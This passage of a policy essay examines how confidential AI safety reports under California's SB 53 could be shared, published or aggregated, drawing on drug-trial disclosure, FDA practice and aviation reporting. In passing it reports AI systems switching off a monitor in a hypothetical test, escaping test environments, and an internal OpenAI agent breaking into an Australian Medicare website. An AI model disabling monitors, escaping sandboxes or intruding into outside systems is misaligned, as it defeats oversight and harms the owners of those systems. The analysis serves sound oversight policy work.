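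Roche also argued that regulators, rather than outsiders, should review such detailed information. But the European Medicines Agency also lacked the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The AI Office could make the same mistake, since it receives much of a developer's documentation only on request.

The Cochrane team eventually obtained 107 reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) analyzed 46 trials, including 20 on Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and caused nausea in about 4 more patients in every 100 and vomiting in about 5 more. The trials could not show whether it prevented pneumonia,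 because none of them had defined the illness.

Specialists still disagree about oseltamivir. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites observational studies suggesting that it reduces deaths among severely ill patients. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, pooled 15 trials and found no reduction in hospital admissions, although the estimate for high-risk patients was imprecise. The full reports showed that the manufacturer's trials could not support the claims governments had relied on, though they did not settle the disagreement.

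*Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG, Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments, compared full study reports with shorter documents. The agency looked for 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and which side effects occurred. Full study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, compared with 51 percent for entries in public registries and 46 percent for journal articles. The entries and articles had formats to follow, but California's internal-use summary has none, so it could easily leave out more.

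### A warning that did not reach doctors

Tamiflu's files mostly concerned whether the drug worked, but with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), the FDA held evidence that the drug might harm patients. In August 2006 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, gave the agency an analysis of 42 trials in which patients on the drug had about 30 percent more heart problems caused by poor blood flow. The FDA did not alert doctors, and the drug's label did not mention the finding.

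Most doctors learned of the concern in May 2007, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published their own analysis and estimated a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack. They had found many of the trials on a website where GlaxoSmithKline posted its results, as it had agreed to do after a 2004 lawsuit. Doshi and colleagues consider that disclosure critical to uncovering the harm.

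The European Medicines Agency suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted it that year but began to lift the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. The first estimates may have been too high, and the FDA had some reason to study the data before issuing a warning. But for nine months doctors had kept prescribing the drug without knowing that the manufacturer's own analysis had raised the possibility of an increase in heart attacks, when many could have chosen another treatment.

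### How the files opened

A 2007 act of Congress requires companies and universities to register most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually to post the results within a year of a trial's main completion date. Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials with results due, 41 percent had posted them on time and 64 percent had posted them at all. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) reported that uncollected fines under the law had passed $5 billion by late 2021, which they blame on a lack of political will.

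Their study, which updates the 2008 one, still found some improvement. Among four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, journals accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials, compared with 4 of 37 for the older drugs (the update counts one older trial differently). The law may explain only part of the improvement, because medical journals had started requiring registration two years earlier and lawsuits had drawn attention to the problem. The newer sample is also small, and one drug accounted for five of its six unpublished trials.

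Even a badly enforced registry lets outsiders count the missing results. Nobody outside Cal OES can do that for internal-use summaries.

**The European Union** went further. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency announced that it would release clinical study reports once it had decided on a drug. European regulators replied to Doshi and colleagues in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They accepted that the old secrecy could not last but worried about patients' privacy and careless reanalysis. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the agency publishes the reports on its website without waiting for a request. It suspended most publication in 2018 during its move from London to Amsterdam and resumed it in stages from 2023.

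Companies challenged the agency's releases in court and lost. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against PTC Therapeutics, which wanted to keep a report on a muscular dystrophy drug secret, and against the animal health company MSD. The court held that the agency did not have to presume such reports confidential. A company has to identify the passages it wants to protect and explain concretely how their release would harm it.

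Anyone who asks the Commission for an AI developer's Model Report should cite these rulings. The Commission could answer that the drug cases concerned decisions it had already made, but that it is still supervising the AI model.

Canada has the clearest rule. A 2014 law let its drug regulator, Health Canada, disclose confidential business information to people working to protect public health. When Peter Doshi, who worked on the Tamiflu review, asked for study reports on flu drugs and human papillomavirus vaccines, Health Canada would release them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found that condition unreasonable, in part because it defeated the law's purpose of making drug safety information more transparent.

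Regulations that Canada adopted in 2019 end the confidentiality of most clinical information once Health Canada has made its final decision on a drug, even if it rejects the drug. The exceptions are information that the company did not use to support its application and descriptions of test methods that only that company uses. A similar rule for AI would release the finding, in the invented summary discussed earlier, that a model switched off its monitor, but it would protect the method of planting fake passwords to expose that behavior. Such a rule would be close to right for AI, although it would also need an exception for security.

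The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started publishing its rejection letters in 2025. In these "complete response letters", the agency explains to a company why it will not approve a drug in its current form. The FDA posted more than 200 old letters in July and promised in September to release new ones promptly.

The case for publishing the letters is strong, because companies had described their own rejections selectively. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency gave, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026), a column by the head of an advocacy group. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) warns that this pattern could mislead patients and investors.

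But the policy has been unstable. The agency paused releases in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed releases days later. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates FDA regulations, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In November, Liu (2026) reported what looked like another pause in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, but Hobbs (2026) discussed two letters from that month in *Watchdog Wednesday*.

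An agency can withdraw a policy of this kind whenever its leaders or priorities change. If California wants the public to see anything from the internal-use summaries, the Legislature should write the rule itself and fund the redaction. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, explained that the agency had earlier declined to publish the letters because it lacked the staff to redact them, not because industry objected. Redaction should be much easier for Cal OES, which receives summaries from only a few companies.

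### Whether openness slowed drug development

There seems to be no good study of whether the European or Canadian releases reduced innovation. The FDA approved 18 novel drugs in 2007 and 50 in 2024, so drug development did not collapse after the registration law. The comparison can't show much more than that, because drugs take many years to develop and much else changed over the period.

The evidence that companies learn from their rivals' failures is better. Joshua Krieger of Harvard Business School found in a 2021 study that drug companies became more than twice as likely to abandon a project after a competitor's project failed in the same disease area with the same technology. This supports developers who argue that a failed safeguard is valuable information. It also suggests that openness can save an industry money, since companies stop repeating work that probably won't succeed. The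 public gains if, before relying on a safeguard, a second AI developer learns that it doesn't work.

Disclosure is also less of a threat to drug companies than to AI companies, because drug companies have patents and, for several years after approval, the law stops makers of generic copies from relying on their trial data. AI developers depend much more on secrecy, so the lack of visible damage in the drug industry does not prove that publishing an AI risk assessment would be harmless. It is stronger evidence that publishing bare findings of danger would do little harm, because a competitor in either industry could not turn those findings into a product.

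### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest difference is that the FDA can demand raw data, analyze it independently and refuse approval if the company does not cooperate, while Cal OES receives only a summary and has no approval power. The FDA noticed the weak antidepressant trials and the unsupported claims for Tamiflu because it had the full results. A reader with only the companies' summaries might well have missed both. Secrecy could therefore do more damage in California than it did in drug regulation, where at least the FDA could check the companies' work.

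Before a trial starts, the FDA also learns what the company intends to measure. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues say this prevents companies from hiding trials from the agency or changing the main outcome afterward. Under SB 53, a developer can see its results before deciding what to summarize. Requiring developers to give Cal OES a confidential list of planned assessments would fix much of this problem with little extra work and without revealing anything to competitors. New York's new office could probably require such a list under its power to add reporting duties.

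In other ways the drug cases make publication look more useful than it would be for internal models. A doctor who learns that Avandia may harm the heart can prescribe something else, but a member of the public who learns that an unreleased model switched off its monitor can do very little. The people who could act on that information are developers with similar safeguards, companies whose systems the model might attack, and researchers able to spot a flawed test. They would also find an AI assessment harder to check than a drug trial, because it follows no standard format and they might need access to the model.

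Some AI findings could also help an attacker. The sensitive part of a drug trial report is mostly information about patients, which a regulator can remove without hiding the result. The result itself, such as the rate of nausea, is hard to misuse. But a report that shows which questions about dangerous viruses a model answers well could help a criminal even with all names removed.

Delaying release would reduce this danger, but the drug rules provide no obvious date for it. Europe and Canada release reports after the regulator's decision on a drug, and no regulator makes a decision about an internal model. California could instead release a redacted summary a year after the developer stops using the model. It would still have to withhold some details, because the developer's next model may have the same safeguards and weaknesses.

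## Passing confidential reports between agencies and countries

The office that receives a confidential report cannot always act on it. Cal OES has no authority over a server in another country, and it cannot sue a developer over a misleading summary because only the Attorney General can. SB 53 lets the state pass some reports to other parts of government, but probably not internal-use summaries.

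### California's transfer clause

As enacted, California's section 22757.13(e) allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from protected employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

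After considering those risks, officials may still send the report. The clause does not require them to tell the developer, remove sensitive passages or get a promise of secrecy from the recipient. The Attorney General's annual report on whistleblowing must not include anything that compromises an employee's confidentiality, but officials do not have to consider that risk when they pass on an employee's full report. This looks like a drafting oversight, and it could reveal who made the report, since only a few people at the company may have known what it describes.

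Other states and foreign governments are not on the list. "Appropriate state agencies" could include New York's new office, but it more naturally means California's own agencies.

### Why the summaries probably stay at Cal OES

When a legislature lists some things, courts often infer that it meant to leave out others. That inference is fairly strong here because the next subdivision exempts all three kinds of confidential report from public-records requests, naming each one. The drafters had the summaries in mind and left them out of the transfer clause. The need-to-know rule also supports this inference.

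However, that rule limits access to "personnel" with a specific need to know, and does not specify whose personnel. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office who is investigating a misleading summary plainly needs to read it, and the ban on misleading statements would be almost impossible to enforce if the Act prevented that. The better reading is that the Attorney General can see a summary to enforce the Act, but a federal agency or a legislative committee cannot get one just because it would be useful.

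For an incident report about an internal model, the transfer clause would determine which bodies may receive it, and the need-to-know rule would determine who within those bodies may open it.

The information in a summary could still reach other agencies in two ways. An employee could describe it in a report to the Attorney General, who may send that report to the federal government. From 2027, the developer will also have to file a summary in New York, and the office that receives it may share it with other government bodies.

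| Recipient | Can California send incident reports? | Can it send internal-use summaries? | Public-records law that applies to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Yes | Probably, for enforcement | California's, with SB 53's exemption |
| Other California agencies | Yes | Doubtful | California's, with SB 53's exemption |
| State Legislature | Yes | Probably not | The Legislature's own records law |
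| Federal agencies | Yes | Probably not | Freedom of Information Act |
| Agencies in other states | Probably not | Probably not | That state's |
| Foreign governments | No express power | Probably not | That country's |

### What happens to secrecy on the way

SB 53 exempts the reports themselves from the California Public Records Act, so the exemption should still apply when another California agency holds a copy. It is less clear that the exemption covers a memo the other agency writes about the report.

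Sharing can also waive an exemption. Under the Public Records Act, an agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally cannot withhold it from the next person who asks. This rule does not apply when the agency gives the record to a government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. The head of the receiving agency must authorize in writing the people who may see it. Cal OES should therefore get the agreement before it sends anything, even though SB 53 does not require it. An accidental release is less damaging legally. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the city had not waived its rights by mistakenly handing over privileged documents.

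California's exemption does not bind a federal agency. Once the agency has the report, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency needs a federal exemption to refuse. The exemption for confidential commercial information would usually apply, especially if the agency had promised secrecy, which matters under the *Argus Leader* decision.

Responsibility for a leak depends on who leaks. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act and can lose their job. California makes it a misdemeanor for officials to disclose confidential information for money, but SB 53 adds no penalty for carelessness. If five offices hold identical copies, the developer may never find out which one leaked. Cal OES could reduce this problem with little effort by marking each copy differently.

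Congress has solved the records problem for critical infrastructure. A 2002 law protects information about infrastructure weaknesses that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department shares that information with a state, the protection still applies and overrides the state's records law. California cannot override federal law, so only Congress could give SB 53 reports equivalent protection when they are shared with federal agencies.

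### How the FDA shares files

The FDA has a more developed system, which it uses for drug and food safety. Its regulations, sections 20.88 and 20.89 of title 21, cover state and foreign officials respectively. Before the FDA shares a company's confidential commercial information, it takes these steps:

1. The other agency states in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information from public disclosure.
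2. It promises in writing not to disclose the information unless the company consents or the FDA confirms that the information is no longer confidential.
3. The FDA finds a reason to share, such as a benefit to public health or the other agency's ability to act faster.

Sharing a record under these rules does not count as releasing it to the public, so the FDA can still refuse a records request for it.

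The first step is important because an agency's own records law could force it to publish a report it had promised to keep confidential. The drawback is that an agency in a state or country with very open records may be unable to give the assurance, and would then receive nothing or a redacted copy.

Trade secrets about how a company makes its products have stronger protection, and the regulations generally require the company's written permission before the FDA shares them. Since 2012, Congress has allowed the FDA to share them without that permission, but only with foreign governments the agency has certified as able to protect them, and mainly for factory inspections and drugs likely to cause serious harm. In 2017 the FDA and European authorities signed a commitment that let the FDA send those authorities full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

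Cal OES could copy most of this for incident reports without new legislation, because the transfer clause leaves it free to set conditions. But the Legislature would have to allow transfers of summaries first. The FDA's distinction between commercial information and manufacturing secrets would also suit AI. A foreign regulator may need to know that a model escapes a common type of sandbox, but rarely how the developer trained it.

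The comparison is limited because the FDA and its European counterpart regulate the same products and can each act on what they learn. Most governments have no regulator for frontier models, so they would have little power to act on the confidential reports they received.

### Exchange under the EU AI Act

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, so more than one government may receive the report from the start. Under Article 75, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it cannot get what it needs itself. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authority has the same duty of secrecy as the AI Office under Article 78.

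Sharing outside the Union is harder. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if the exchange is necessary, complies with any relevant international and trade agreements, and takes place under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This resembles the FDA's system, although the Act does not specify what the foreign regulator must promise. There appears to be no public arrangement of this kind with a US agency for reports on AI models.

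Cal OES could perhaps qualify as a foreign regulator under Article 78(5), but it has no express power to send the AI Office anything in return. The AI Office would be sharing full Model Reports, while Cal OES could not even confirm what its own summaries contain. A federal agency would be a more natural partner, but it would have little to offer in return because the federal government does not require developers to report.

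### What the AI institutes have agreed

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test models and study their risks. The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 on joint testing, research and information sharing on what models can do. A wider network began in November 2024 with ten members, including Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

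These agreements are mainly about science and are not binding treaties. Their public terms do not set out an FDA-style procedure for handling company secrets, so secrecy depends largely on each institute's national law and its contracts with developers. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, after the companies had agreed to give them access.

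Relying on a developer's consent to share information works well for planned tests but poorly for incidents. None of these arrangements requires an institute to warn another country that a model has broken into that country's systems, and an institute cannot warn anyone about an incident that the developer has not reported.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the incident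 happened during "internal training and evaluation".

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, at an address used for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

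| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew | Would a duty to tell Australia within 72 hours of discovery have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Probably nobody, for most of it | No |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI | Yes, by at least 26 days |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI and, from September 11, Services Australia | Only if the duty named the right recipient |

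The main harm from the 29-day delay was that the website stayed vulnerable. OpenAI knew that an outsider could make the server carry out instructions without a password, but the agency that could fix the flaw didn't know about it. Once Services Australia's staff started checking the tip, they confirmed the flaw within about two days and began work on a fix. If they had heard in mid-August, they could probably have fixed it before the end of the month.

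The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A month's delay involving a website that held individual medical records could have done much more harm.

California's law would not have filled the gap. The breach hurt nobody, so it could have qualified as a critical safety incident only under the deception clause. Even then, the report would have gone to Cal OES by about August 27, and the transfer clause does not mention foreign governments. The warning would have reached the Australian government only if Cal OES chose to tell the federal government and the federal government chose to pass it on. The Act's whistleblower protections also name the Attorney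 General and federal authorities but no foreign ones.

The Australian government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticized the government, whose incident procedures work for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognize a new kind of incident like this one. As a result, officials did not consider the wider implications early. A reporting duty should therefore name one office that takes reports at any hour and must alert the other offices.

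The review recommended that Australia "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behavior as well as hacking. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presents this as a firm plan. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and intends to introduce legislation in 2027, but has not published the details.

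Bot Mutiny reports that the review also proposed protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, along the lines of Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Under those rules, cybersecurity officials can use information a company volunteers to respond to an attack, but generally not to build a civil or regulatory case against it. This is a promising model for sharing AI reports because it limits what each recipient can do with a report as well as who may read it. Such protection should not stop the new regulator from punishing a company based on other evidence or penalizing a late report.

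### The US and China channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts about incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

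Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told The Axios Show that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). A breach like Australia's could fit the first category, but nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

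The agreement is between two governments and, as announced, places no duty on companies. American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know of, and they rely on developers to volunteer that information or on California to forward it. SB 53 does not restrict what the federal government does with a report after receiving it. A developer might reasonably fear that a report of its model's failure would reach Beijing, the government most interested in copying the model.

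That fear should shape what goes through the channel, but it is a weak argument against having one. An alert about an escaped agent could identify the systems under attack and explain how to recognize and block the agent, without describing how the model works or what its safeguards are. Warnings could be useful in both directions. In the same interview, according to Brown, Bessent cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

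### How widely to share

Each additional copy of a report gives attackers another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding a report has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 6 percent with three offices and about 18 percent with ten. In practice, the risk varies between offices, and they often use the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once.

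Hackers have breached government systems that held confidential industry files. In January 2024 they got into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence that data had been stolen, but warned companies that the hackers might have had access to it. In 2020 hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency and later posted some of them online, including messages they had altered. Summaries of internal AI use would interest the same kinds of attackers, particularly if the summaries described how a company guards its model weights.

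The Medicare breach is evidence of the opposite risk. Services Australia could have fixed its website with a few lines of information that revealed no AI trade secrets. The case for sharing warnings widely and quickly is therefore very strong, but the case for sending full reports to many agencies is much weaker. An agency should receive a full report only after it has named a decision the report would help it make and given the kind of written commitment the FDA requires.

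By that standard, California's clause gives incident reports too little protection, because they can go to several parts of government without any promise of secrecy. It also restricts internal-use summaries too much, because a federal team that tests models could use them to choose what to examine. The Legislature could fix both problems by requiring every recipient to commit in writing to secrecy and by adding the summaries to the list of documents that can be shared. It should also let Cal OES warn any government whose systems a model has attacked, using only the details needed to stop the attack.

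## Publishing anonymous totals from confidential reports

Almost everything that developers file under SB 53 stays with the state, and the public will have to rely on two annual reports, due from January 1, 2027, to learn about it. Cal OES must report on critical safety incidents and the Attorney General on warnings from employees, both using "anonymized and aggregated information". Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries.

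### California's two reports

The Cal OES report, under section 22757.13(g), covers incidents the agency has reviewed since its previous report. The first report should go back to January 1, 2026, when the duty began, because there is no earlier one. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The Attorney General's report, under section 22757.14(d), has the same exclusions and must also protect the employees' confidentiality. It covers only reports the Attorney General has reviewed, so it would not include a warning an engineer raised inside the company or with a federal agency.

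The Act requires both documents to go to the Legislature and the Governor. It doesn't expressly require publication, but the public should still be able to read them. The California Legislature's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public register, lists the Cal OES report as due on January 1 and has a space for a link to it. The exemption from public-records requests covers the original filings, not the annual reports. The annual reports may be late. A California Legislature analysis of another bill found 23 Cal OES reports on past disasters still unfinished, some from as far back as 2017.

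Cal OES's first total could be zero, even though the Governor of California referred in November to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Officials decided that the best-known case, the Hugging Face breach, fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities about that breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, so California's total could leave out an event that European officials know about. Readers could get a very poor idea of what happened from a zero, even if it correctly counted the incidents the law covers. Cal OES could avoid this misunderstanding by also publishing how many reports it received but judged to fall outside the definition.

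The Act does not require a published total of internal-use summaries. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, so Cal OES could publish how many reports involved it. The Attorney General could also count the employee reports that concerned internal use, but no one could tell from either count whether companies are filing their summaries.

### New York and Illinois leave more room

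The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* requires the state's first annual report, due on January 1, 2028, to contain anonymous incident totals, recommended changes to the law and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". The new office could use that last clause to publish how many internal-use summaries it received and from how many companies, or it could decide that this information isn't relevant. The Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same list but set the first deadline at January 1, 2029, two years after developers start filing.

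New York's total could also be more complete than California's, because a developer that follows a designated federal standard must still send New York copies of its incident reports.

Both states do somewhat better than California, but only because they allow their agencies to publish more. Neither requires its agency to publish a total for internal-use summaries.

### Three incidents and five companies

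Removing names works well when thousands of people file reports, but very few companies build frontier models. Suppose that a state's law covers five developers, A to E, and that they report three incidents in 2027:

| Incident | Date | Type | Model | Internal use? | What the public already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 9 | Deception | Coding agent | Yes | Company C's coding service went offline that day |
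| 2 | June 17 | Deception | General assistant | No | Nothing |
| 3 | August 21 | Loss of control | Robot controller | No | A newspaper reported that a warehouse robot using company B's model had injured a worker |

The date of the first incident points to company C. In the third incident, the model type identifies company B if no other company sells a robot controller. Hiding the model type would not help much, because the loss-of-control category requires death or injury, and the newspaper has described an injury.

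Incident 2 is safer, since any of the five companies could have had it. But if the state adds that the incidents happened at three different companies, only A, D and E could have had Incident 2. If A did not have it, A then knows that D or E did.

Comparing totals from several states makes it easier to identify the incidents behind them. If California counts three incidents and New York counts two, the one missing from New York's total may have involved a model with no connection to that state.

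Researchers have used news stories to identify people in much larger datasets. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard bought a year of hospital records without names from Washington State for $50. She took 81 cases from newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, and for 35 of them, or 43 percent, she found exactly one matching record.

### What is left after hiding small numbers

Statistical agencies often protect small groups by hiding small counts. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, does not let researchers publish patient counts from 1 to 10. The table applies that rule, and a gentler one that hides only 1 and 2, to the invented incidents:

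| | Actual count | Hide 1 and 2 | Hide 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 3 | 3 | Fewer than 11 |
| Deception | 2 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Loss of control | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Weight theft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Involving internal use | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |

Under the Medicare rule, Cal OES might publish "fewer than 11" every year, and readers could not tell whether incidents had tripled. The less strict rule would let it publish the total but no useful breakdown. It would have to hide the counts for both deception and loss of control, because a reader who saw the total of 3 and the 2 for deception could subtract to find the other count. Percentages would not help, since "33 percent involved internal use" means one incident out of three.

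The state could combine several years of reports until the total was large enough to publish. But at three incidents a year, it would take four years to reach 11, and models change far too quickly for the state to wait that long.

Hiding the counts of incidents would be a mistake. Medicare's rule protects patients, who could suffer if others learned about their illnesses. A company has much less claim to that kind of privacy, and the Act's list of protected interests includes trade secrets and security but not reputation. Cal OES must anonymize the information, but it can do so by leaving out names, exact dates and descriptions of models. Someone who had read about the warehouse accident would learn from a "1" beside loss of control only that the company had probably reported it. A zero would be more revealing, because it would suggest either that the company had not reported the accident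 or that the state thought the law did not apply, and the public should be able to ask which was true.

The employee reports need more protection because the Act's reporting channel is for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a company may have only a few of them. If the Attorney General published that one report concerned a hidden test result, managers might work out who sent it. Publishing only a single total for these reports, or even a range, is safer.

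### Aviation publishes the stories

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

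NASA's analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it. They then remove names and companies, make dates and times less precise, and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter. The public database gives the month of an event but not the day, and includes the reporter's own account of what went wrong. NASA says the program has never exposed a reporter's identity. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

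California could not copy this directly. One story among 100,000 is hard to trace, but readers would know who was involved if AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, even if the account left out the names. NASA's system also protects individuals, so it suits employee reports to the Attorney General better than reports by companies.

Cal OES could still publish the lessons of an incident without describing it. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, it could warn developers that agents may use an internal software-package service to reach the internet, and advise them to check their own. It would not have to give a date or confirm that an incident had happened. GovAI recommends sharing lessons across the industry, and notes that the public learned of recent incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. A timely warning would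 probably prevent more harm than an annual total, although Cal OES would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

### The device reports that doctors could not see

The FDA has tried the opposite approach, in which companies combine reports before the public sees anything. Makers of medical devices normally report injuries and malfunctions one by one, and the FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, the agency let some companies send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, and it kept these summaries out of the database.

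Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while companies sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the hidden one. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have had good reason to think the staplers were much more reliable than they were.

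The FDA ended the program that year and released the old data, about 5.7 million reports covering two decades. When it recounted the stapler reports, it found nearly 110,000 from 2011 to 2018, including 412 deaths. In 2021 it tightened the rules for staplers used inside the body. Companies can still summarize many malfunctions, but those summaries now go into the public database.

Summaries were a sensible way to handle thousands of similar malfunctions. They did damage because doctors could not see them and the public database looked complete without them. California's annual report could mislead readers in the same way if they take it as a full account of what developers told the state. Cal OES should state at the top of the report that the total excludes internal-use summaries, and give the number of summaries it received.

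The comparison is limited because the device summaries described problems that had already happened to patients, while an internal-use summary may describe a risk that has harmed nobody. The number of summaries would show only whether companies were filing them, not how dangerous their models were.

### Figures worth publishing

Four figures would be useful, but California's required reports do not supply all of them:

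| Figure | Can Cal OES work it out? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of each type | Yes | Shows which dangers are occurring |
| Share involving internal use | Yes, though companies may classify tests differently | Shows how much happens before or without a release |
| Time to detection | Only roughly | Shows how well developers watch their models |
| Share later confirmed | Only if reviewers record a conclusion | Shows how reliable the first reports are |

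**Time to detection** is hard to calculate because the required fields include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Cal OES can estimate the discovery date from the filing deadline. If an incident happened on March 1 and the company reported it on May 10, 70 days later, a company that met the 15-day deadline discovered it between day 55 and day 70. New York's 72-hour deadline would narrow that to between day 67 and day 70. Adding a discovery date field to the form would be simpler, even if it were optional.

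**Confirmation** needs a decision by Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but does not have to reach a finding. The agency could classify reports as confirmed, not confirmed or still open. Confirming every report would not necessarily be reassuring, because it could mean that companies were waiting until they were certain before reporting.

### More reports can mean less danger

Developers can reasonably object that a bare total will mislead people. Suppose 20 incidents happen in one year and companies detect a fifth of them, so the state receives 4 reports. The next year only 10 happen, but better monitoring catches 8. The published total doubles although the number of incidents has halved, and newspapers would probably report that AI had become more dangerous. NASA similarly warns users of its aviation database that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens.

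The usual remedy is a denominator, a measure of how much activity produced the incidents. The easiest one is the number of covered developers. New York will publish a list of large developers, but it will omit smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents. A count of companies also gives little indication of how heavily they use their models. A better denominator would be the number of hours that agents ran inside the companies, together with the share of those hours that the companies monitored. In the example above, if that share had risen sharply, readers would have reason not to assume that the danger had doubled along with the total.

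Companies may regard their agent hours as a trade secret, but the state could publish one rounded total for all developers. Even a rounded total can reveal a company's approximate hours if that company accounts for nearly all the activity, and statistical agencies often withhold totals for that reason. In that case, publishing a broad range would be safer.

Cal OES would have to ask for these numbers. New York's office could probably require them by rule, along with the discovery date. It has until January 2028 to publish its first report, but it would need to write the rule early in 2027 so that companies could record the numbers from the start.

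## Liability for false or misleading confidential statements

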